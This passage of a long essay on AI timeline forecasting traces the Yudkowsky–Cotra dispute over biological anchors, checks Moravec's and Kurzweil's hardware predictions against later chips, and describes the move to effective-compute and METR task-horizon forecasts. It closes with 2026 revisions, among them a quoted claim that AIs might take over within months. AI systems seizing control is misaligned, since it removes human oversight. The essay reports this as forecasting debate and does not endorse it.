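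In those same comments, Kokotajlo treated the law as important evidence that hidden biases had shaped Cotra's inputs, while the commenter Adam Shimi thought the rest of Yudkowsky's argument would be unchanged without it. Shimi is right about shared error, because the collection includes AI forecasts made by many different methods, and a habit of saying "thirty years" would count against all of them, not particularly against those based on biology. Different inputs moved the median of Cotra's model anywhere from about 2040 to 2090, so she could have steered it towards a comfortable date, but that doesn't show that she did. Karnofsky added that his own median was 40 years away, and that several people who had used the report had medians of 15 years or less.

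### A ceiling or a best guess

Karnofsky's main complaint was that Yudkowsky had attacked an assumption Cotra didn't make, that developers would build transformative AI by training one huge network with the methods of 2020. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* quotes her reasoning that by the time such training is affordable, somebody will plausibly have built transformative AI either that way or by a cheaper route. An unexpected method would then make AI arrive sooner, but the calculation would still give a rough latest date.

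Cotra's argument differs from the older forecasts. Moravec and Kurzweil expected machines to match people once they had about as much computing power as a brain, with some allowance for the software. As Karnofsky reads it, Cotra's argument requires only that one expensive method would work and that people prefer cheaper ones.

Yudkowsky questioned whether the expensive method would work. He suspected that a GPT-style network scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, and called the assumption that it would keep improving tentative and probably false. Karnofsky called that assumption "tentative and probably true", if developers also had decades to improve the design and build training environments. He pointed out that neural networks had produced most of the recent advances, and saw no reason to be confident that something else would replace them by 2040.

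Yudkowsky also had his OpenPhil character raise a good objection, asking how Yudkowsky could know that the report's date was too late if the report didn't give even a rough upper limit on the date. He conceded that there was "some justice to that." He concluded that the biological estimate provides almost no information about timing, and that his belief that AI would come sooner rested on other grounds.

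The defence also creates a problem for Cotra. By her own account, the reasoning about routes that need less computation means that the model's probabilities should be too low. She still used them as central estimates because she thought other distortions pushed them up. Yudkowsky's criticism is much stronger against that judgment than against the ceiling.

One commenter on Karnofsky's reply thought that even the ceiling needed more support, because evolution and human research search for minds so differently that the computing used by one may not indicate how much the other needs. Karnofsky answered that a difference between two processes doesn't refute the guess that the second will need no more computing than the first. That seems right if researchers can fall back on a search at least as good as evolution's, and it is why the evolution estimate is more useful as a ceiling than as a prediction.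 Karnofsky suspected that Yudkowsky's "Somebody" might have meant it as a ceiling all along.

### In defence of counting compute

The most popular comment on the essay came from Shulman, who had worked on the evolution estimate with Bostrom. Shulman observed that computing for AI had grown by many orders of magnitude, while human labour had grown by only a few. A forecaster who predicts progress from its inputs should therefore consider computing, labour and time, but pay most attention to whichever has changed most. Computing also helps researchers indirectly, by letting them run more experiments and by making new kinds of algorithm worth using. This argument is close to Moravec's pacing factor, and especially to his 1978 explanation of how slow computers had stopped him from trying out ideas.

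Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, objected that knowledge accumulates even if the number of researchers stays the same, so slow growth in that number doesn't imply slow progress in algorithms. She asked whether any reasonable amount of extra computing power would let the tree-search methods of old chess programs match AlphaGo, or let ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, match GPT-3.

Christiano offered some evidence from chess. The program Fritz won the world computer championship in 1995. With modern algorithms, a team could have won it using about a fiftieth of the computing, and with modern hardware, for well under a thousandth of the cost. By that measure, hardware had contributed several times as much as software. But if the goal is to play as well as the programs of 2015, software contributed more, because the old algorithms can't reach that level just by running on faster machines.

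Mark Xu, another commenter, offered an explanation that fits both results. Each algorithm improves with more computing only up to a point, and the main benefit of a new algorithm is that it raises that point. On this view, computing drives most of the progress as long as someone finds the next algorithm in time. Kosoy saw that this brought back the old assumption. She thought it could justify using biology as an upper limit, but not Cotra's calculation for a brain-sized network trained with the algorithms of 2020, because those algorithms might stop improving long before the network reached that size.

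Cannell agreed with Shulman about hardware, and both thought Yudkowsky had argued against a straw man of Moravec. This matters to Yudkowsky's case because the sequence starts with a failed forecast that Moravec didn't make. But correcting the date doesn't supply the missing curve, and Yudkowsky's objection about knowledge also applies to Moravec's actual argument.

Karnofsky didn't think Cotra's similarity to Moravec counted against her. He thought Moravec's 1988 forecast, which put AI a few decades away, looked good compared with the common view that AI wasn't worth thinking about. Cannell was more critical of Cotra. He agreed with Yudkowsky that she had spread her probabilities over several anchors with little basis in engineering, and he expected most readers to ignore the adjustable inputs and remember the median.

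### Scott Alexander's verdict

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, reviewed the dispute in February 2022, four years before he looked back at the forecast in a less favourable review. He was most persuaded by Yudkowsky's arguments that forecasters shouldn't use biological anchors at all and that sudden changes of method are more realistic than steady algorithmic progress. He was less sure that such changes would reduce the computing AI needs. The last big change had increased it, since deep learning needs far more computing than Moravec had in mind.

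Two points on the other side moved him. Christiano's comparisons suggested that natural and artificial devices usually differ by only a few orders of magnitude. Shulman's view that new methods appear once the computing power for them is available gave him a reason to think that the amount of computing power matters. He therefore gave the report some weight, but it barely changed his mind because it agreed with what he already believed from other forecasts.

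Alexander also asked whether that agreement was a good sign. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus had a median of 2052, the same as Cotra's model, and 352 AI researchers in a survey led by Grace had given 2062 for machines that outperform people at every task. Either several methods had led to the right answer, or everyone had adjusted their assumptions until the answer looked sensible. He noted that the Metaculus users could have read Cotra's report, in which case their agreement would be weak evidence. The researchers couldn't have read it, because they answered the survey before she wrote it.

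## 2022 to 2026: how the forecasts fared and what replaced the brain estimate

The hardware forecasts fell due first. Checking them takes care, because a computer's speed depends on how precisely it handles each number. The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by how fast they solve a large set of linear equations, using 64 binary digits, or bits, for each number. Makers of graphics cards, the cheapest source of arithmetic for a home user, usually quote speeds for 32-bit numbers. Neural networks work well with less precise numbers, and recent cards process 16-bit and 4-bit numbers much faster. The table gives the year by which each speed was available. For the $1,000 computer, it uses the rated peak speeds of single Nvidia cards that cost less than $1,000 at launch.

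| Operations per second | Top supercomputer, 64-bit | Card under $1,000, 32-bit | Card under $1,000, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 2002 | 2017 | 2017 |
| 10¹⁴ | 2005 | Not by January 2025 | 2020 |
| 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2013 | Not by January 2025 | Not by January 2025 |

Moravec's dates held up well, and some were too cautious. In 1988 he expected $10 million to buy 10¹³ operations a second before 2010. Virginia Tech passed that speed in 2003 with a cluster of 1,100 Apple computers that cost about $5 million. He expected $1,000 to buy the same speed by 2030, and Nvidia's GTX 1080 Ti reached it in 2017 at $699. His 1998 forecast of 10¹⁴ operations a second for $1,000 in the 2020s came true in 2020 if 16-bit arithmetic counts. With 32-bit numbers, the $999 RTX 5080 of January 2025 reaches about 5.6 × 10¹³. But after inflation, $1,000 in 1998 was equivalent to nearly $2,000 by 2025, and the $1,999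 RTX 5090 does slightly more than 10¹⁴.

These comparisons slightly favor Moravec, though his forecast date of 2030 has not yet arrived. A card needs a computer around it, programs rarely reach the card's peak speed, and the fast 16-bit circuits only multiply matrices, whereas he was counting general-purpose instructions.

Kurzweil's forecasts did worse. He expected a supercomputer to reach 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second by 2010, and China's Tianhe-2 did so in 2013. He expected $1,000 to buy that speed around 2020, or in 2023 by his equations. The RTX 5080 graphics card does about 9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second even with 4-bit numbers, less than a twentieth of his figure. If graphics cards have since improved at the 49% a year that Epoch AI found for AI chips, $1,000 buys about a tenth of his figure at the end of 2026. At that rate, a $1,000 card would reach it in late 2032 with 4-bit numbers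 and in late 2039 with 32-bit numbers.

Kurzweil's brain estimate was high, and his price curve was also wrong. The curve he fitted in 2001 gives 5 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second for $1,000 in 2025, about 55 times what the RTX 5080 does with 4-bit numbers and 900 times what it does with 32-bit ones. Computing kept getting cheaper, but the acceleration he had described as a law did not continue.

None of this shows whether the brain estimates were right. A cheap graphics card now does about as many operations a second as Moravec thought a brain did, but what it can do depends on the software. Moravec expected machines to equal people a decade or two after such hardware became cheap, so it is too early to judge that part of his forecast.

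### The computing arrived on schedule

Cotra's inputs imply that the largest training run of 2025 would use 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. She assumed that it would cost $1 billion and that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, four times as much as in 2020. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than any earlier model in its records. In 2022, however, Cotra decided that a dollar had bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had thought. With the same spending, that correction gives 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for 2025, about eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

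Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much computation as Cotra estimated a human brain performs while growing up. This was a twentieth of the median for her lifetime anchor (10²⁸ FLOP) and a twenty-thousandth of the median for her short-horizon anchor (10³¹ FLOP). But her anchors assume the methods of 2020. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods, which is well above the lifetime median but about an eightieth of the short-horizon median. If efficiency instead grew at the rate Cotra assumed, a factor of roughly 1.3 a year, the training was equivalent to only 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, below both medians.

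How well the lifetime anchor has fared depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is hard to measure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates for language models, which range from roughly three- to fourfold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) points out that the best-known estimate, threefold a year, covers 2012 to 2023 and only the first stage of training. Its own analysis of models from 2023 to 2025 finds that the compute needed to match an earlier model's ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. Cotra needed the rate for an ability that no model had yet, which none of these studies can observe directly, but they all suggest a rate well above hers.

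### Revisions in 2022 and 2023

By 2022 Cotra had moved her median for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2040 and raised the probability of its arriving by 2036 from 15% to 35%. Her most important reason was that she had lowered her threshold for transformative AI. She had been picturing a model that could do almost any remote job, especially scientific research, but now thought automating most AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could soon do the rest. A model for that job could be smaller and could learn from short pieces of code, so it might not need the compute-intensive long-horizon training she had thought necessary for picking up new skills. She also expected rising investment, and perhaps help from AI itself, to improve chips and algorithms faster than she had assumed. None of her main reasons was a new estimate of the brain's computing power.

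The brain estimate did affect how Cotra read one new result. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that developers get more out of a given amount of computing by training smaller models on more text, at roughly 20 words or word fragments per parameter. Cotra's formula had used about two examples per parameter. Most people took the study to mean that good models would be cheaper to train, but Cotra concluded that the model in her forecast would need more data than she had thought, because she had based its size on the brain. One reader objected that finding a more efficient way to train can hardly make AI more expensive. The reader is right unless a brain-sized model is necessary, which Cotra's estimate had never established.

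Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy kept Ajeya Cotra's distribution of training requirements, with a median of 10³⁶ FLOP using 2020 algorithms, but changed how fast developers reach them. Davidson defined effective compute as the physical computing in a training run multiplied by the quality of the software, so one FLOP with 2025 methods might equal ten with 2020 methods. In his model, chips and algorithms improve faster as investment rises and AI begins to automate research on them. He also allowed for higher spending on the largest run. The median date moved from 2053 to 2043.

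Davidson mainly wanted to know how long it would take to go from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could do all of them. He guessed that this would require about 10,000 times more effective compute, though he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible. With his best-guess inputs, the transition takes about 12 years if AI does none of the research and about five if it helps. When he let the inputs vary, the median was about three years.

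### A date near 2030

In 2025 John Crox updated Davidson's model with Epoch AI's data. Alexander relied on this work in a February 2026 Astral Codex Ten post reviewing Cotra's forecast. He wrote that Cotra and Davidson had been close on spending and the price of computing, but that most of the error came from assuming algorithmic progress of 30% a year when it had been about 200%. With the corrected numbers, the model gives a date of 2030.

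Crox's own account differs from this summary in two ways, the first being how far off the models were. Crox says that Davidson's model projected effective compute to grow 2.5 times a year, against about 12 times in Epoch AI's data. Alexander gives these figures as 3.6 and 10.7. His review also gives 3.6 as the observed growth in physical computing, so he may have taken it from the wrong column. It is also unclear whether Davidson's report assumed 30%. The starting settings of the interactive version give roughly that, but in the text for Open Philanthropy, software quality doubles about once a year and effective compute at first grows about fivefold. The 30% fairly describes Cotra's assumption.

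The second difference matters more. Crox made two changes to the model, and only one of them corrected the growth rates:

| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None (interactive version) | 2040 |
| Epoch AI's growth rates | Late 2034 |
| Lower training requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Crox's date near 2030 is the average across his scenarios, which run from 2026 to 2035. He calculated that full automation needs about 2 × 10³² FLOP instead of 10³⁶ by starting from the best models of late 2024. He estimated that they represented about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute and could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. In Davidson's model, going from 1% of tasks to all of them takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute.

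Crox called this the more debatable change and said the 2.5% was hard to ground in data. Some evidence for it came from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, which had found that two models of the time scored about as well on research engineering problems as people given four hours. His optimistic scenario used 10% and had AI doing every task by the end of 2026, which now looks too early.

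### Was it one wrong number?

Alexander concludes that "mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project". A rough calculation with Cotra's own model supports him. Her median date corresponds to a requirement of about 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 methods. Suppose that algorithms improve threefold each year and nothing else in her model changes:

1. Her figure for 2025, 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, becomes worth about 10²⁹ with 2020 methods.
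2. After 2025, cheaper computing multiplies this by 1.32 a year, higher spending by 1.41 and better algorithms by 3, or about 5.6 altogether.
3. The remaining factor of ten million takes a little over nine years.

That gives 2034, about 18 years earlier than her median and close to the date Crox got by correcting growth rates alone. No other single input error mattered nearly as much. The image-classifier study she relied on implied an improvement of about 1.7 times a year, which was already too slow, and her adjustment for harder tasks increased the error.

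The corrected model gives a sensible date, but that doesn't show that the brain estimate was right. Transformative AI by Cotra's definition hasn't arrived, and Alexander's test, that 2030 "matches the current vibes", compares one forecast with others. The date is also a poor test because it depends so little on the brain estimate in the corrected model. A tenfold error in that estimate still changes the training requirement 63-fold, but at 5.6 times a year that moves the date by 2.4 years instead of five. If the whole requirement rose and fell with the brain estimate, using 10¹³ FLOP/s instead of 10¹⁵ would give a date of about 2030, and 10¹⁷ would give about 2039. If transformative AI did arrive in the early 2030s, it would be hard to say which of the three figures had been right.

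Crox's second change goes further, replacing the requirement that Cotra derived from biology with one about 5,000 times lower. Cotra's formula would give a reduction of about that size if the brain estimate were a hundred times too high, or if the brain estimate were right and the effective horizon were 5,000 times shorter. Data on what AI could do in 2024 can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

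Alexander defends the anchors mainly by arguing that the extreme ones cancel out. If a forecaster keeps only the anchor based on the human brain, with a horizon of hours to days, the model's dates barely change. He leaves open whether this is by design or by luck. The average was therefore stable, but it could still have been wrong.

He also tests the horizons against METR's measurements of how long a task an AI can complete, and concludes that they rule out the anchor with a horizon of seconds, since models can already do tasks that take people hours. This confuses the time a task takes a human expert, which METR measures, with Cotra's horizon, which is how long it takes during training to tell whether a change to the model helped. A model that learned mostly from quick feedback and can do a day's work would be evidence that short horizons are enough.

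Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research identified a flaw that made the 2020 forecast look more certain than it was. Cotra gave a range of 22 orders of magnitude for the computation needed for training, but used single values for algorithmic progress and the trend in computing prices. As a result, her model put less than a 10% chance on dates as early as those most forecasters now give.

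A reader of Alexander's review suggested a less charitable explanation: social pressure had fixed the answer in advance, and with a better figure for algorithms Cotra would have adjusted something else to keep a respectable date. Alexander replied that she had only one suitable study to use and that her other inputs were more or less correct. The reader pointed to the 2022 revision, in which Cotra had found several other ways to get an earlier date. The revision shows that she had room to choose, but it isn't evidence about her motives.

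Alexander thinks half of Yudkowsky's argument has held up. Yudkowsky said that AI would arrive sooner than Cotra's median, either because deep learning succeeded early or because researchers found something better first. Early success from deep learning now looks likely. But he also expected new methods that no smooth trend could represent, and the trends had mostly continued up to early 2026.

### Extrapolating from AI instead of the brain

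Most forecasters now start from what AI systems can already do. METR gives people and AI models the same software tasks and records how long human experts take to complete each task. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of leading models doubled a little less than twice a year.

Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) shows how to get a date from such a trend. If the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time doubles every 170 days, it reaches a month in about four years, at which point AI might start to speed up AI research substantially. The sum has the same form as the three-step argument:

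years to wait = doubling time × log₂(task length needed ÷ task length today)

A month is a guess, much as 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was, but a tenfold error in it shifts the forecast by only a year and a half. The bigger advantage is that both quantities inside the brackets describe work done by AI and people, so the method doesn't require converting synapses into computer operations. Moravec couldn't have used it in 1998, because no AI system did enough general work to measure.

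The new measure is already becoming difficult to use. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, revisits her January forecast that the best model's time horizon would grow from about five hours to about 24 by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. The uncertainty range ran from 5 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. Cotra raised her forecast to over 100 hours and wondered whether the concept was breaking down. A month's project is easier to divide among several people than an hour's debugging, so an AI that reliably does two weeks' work might be able to handle projects of any size.

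Forecasts also depend on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will manage software jobs that would take a person years or decades, provided the results are easy to check and the job needs little invention. Yet it puts the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30%.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, still uses effective compute in its model, but it has used METR's task lengths to set how much effective compute an AI needs to replace a company's programmers. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* also starts from inputs, extending the trends in computing, investment, data, hardware and energy, and argues that all of them could continue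 to 2030. This approach is close to the supply side of Cotra's model, but with a fixed year in place of a biological target.

The change is visible in accounts for general audiences too. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* discusses seven pieces of evidence, including AI companies' revenue, METR's graph and AI's difficulty in running a business, but none is an estimate of the brain's computing power. Kurzweil still compares computers with the brain in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), where he keeps 2029 as his date for human-level AI. Forecasts that take their training requirement from Davidson's 2023 model also rely on the comparison indirectly, since Davidson took his from Cotra.

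### Where Cotra stands now

After 2022 Cotra's dates kept moving earlier. At one point she gave a median of 2031 or 2032 for a milestone substantially weaker than transformative AI as her 2020 report defined it. Under her 2020 model, transformative AI had only about a 10% chance of being affordable by then. In March 2026, by then working at METR, she put a 10% chance on AI fully automating AI research before the end of the year and thought it much more likely within three to five years.

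Cotra's latest statement followed a METR investigation of how much Anthropic's models were speeding up its research. The investigators estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though they wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes that Anthropic has probably crossed the threshold that its safety policy calls dramatic acceleration. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year", but she doesn't offer this as a new median forecast.

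In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. They define this as an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Before METR's report, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had put the chance of such an AI arriving before 2029 at 50%. This large revision rests on a wide range of estimates of one company's speed-up, and at the low end there is hardly any acceleration to extrapolate.

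In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes METR's report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. Continued acceleration depends on whether better models produce enough extra research to make the next improvement come faster, even without more computing power. To study this feedback loop, Davidson uses Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, whereas his 2023 report used the effective compute needed to train the models.

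In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) collects these revisions and notes that many people remain sceptical. Christiano's revision is among the largest. In 2014 he calculated that the computing needed to repeat evolution would still be far out of reach after 35 more years. In November 2026 he said that AIs might take over within six to twelve months, and called for a pause.
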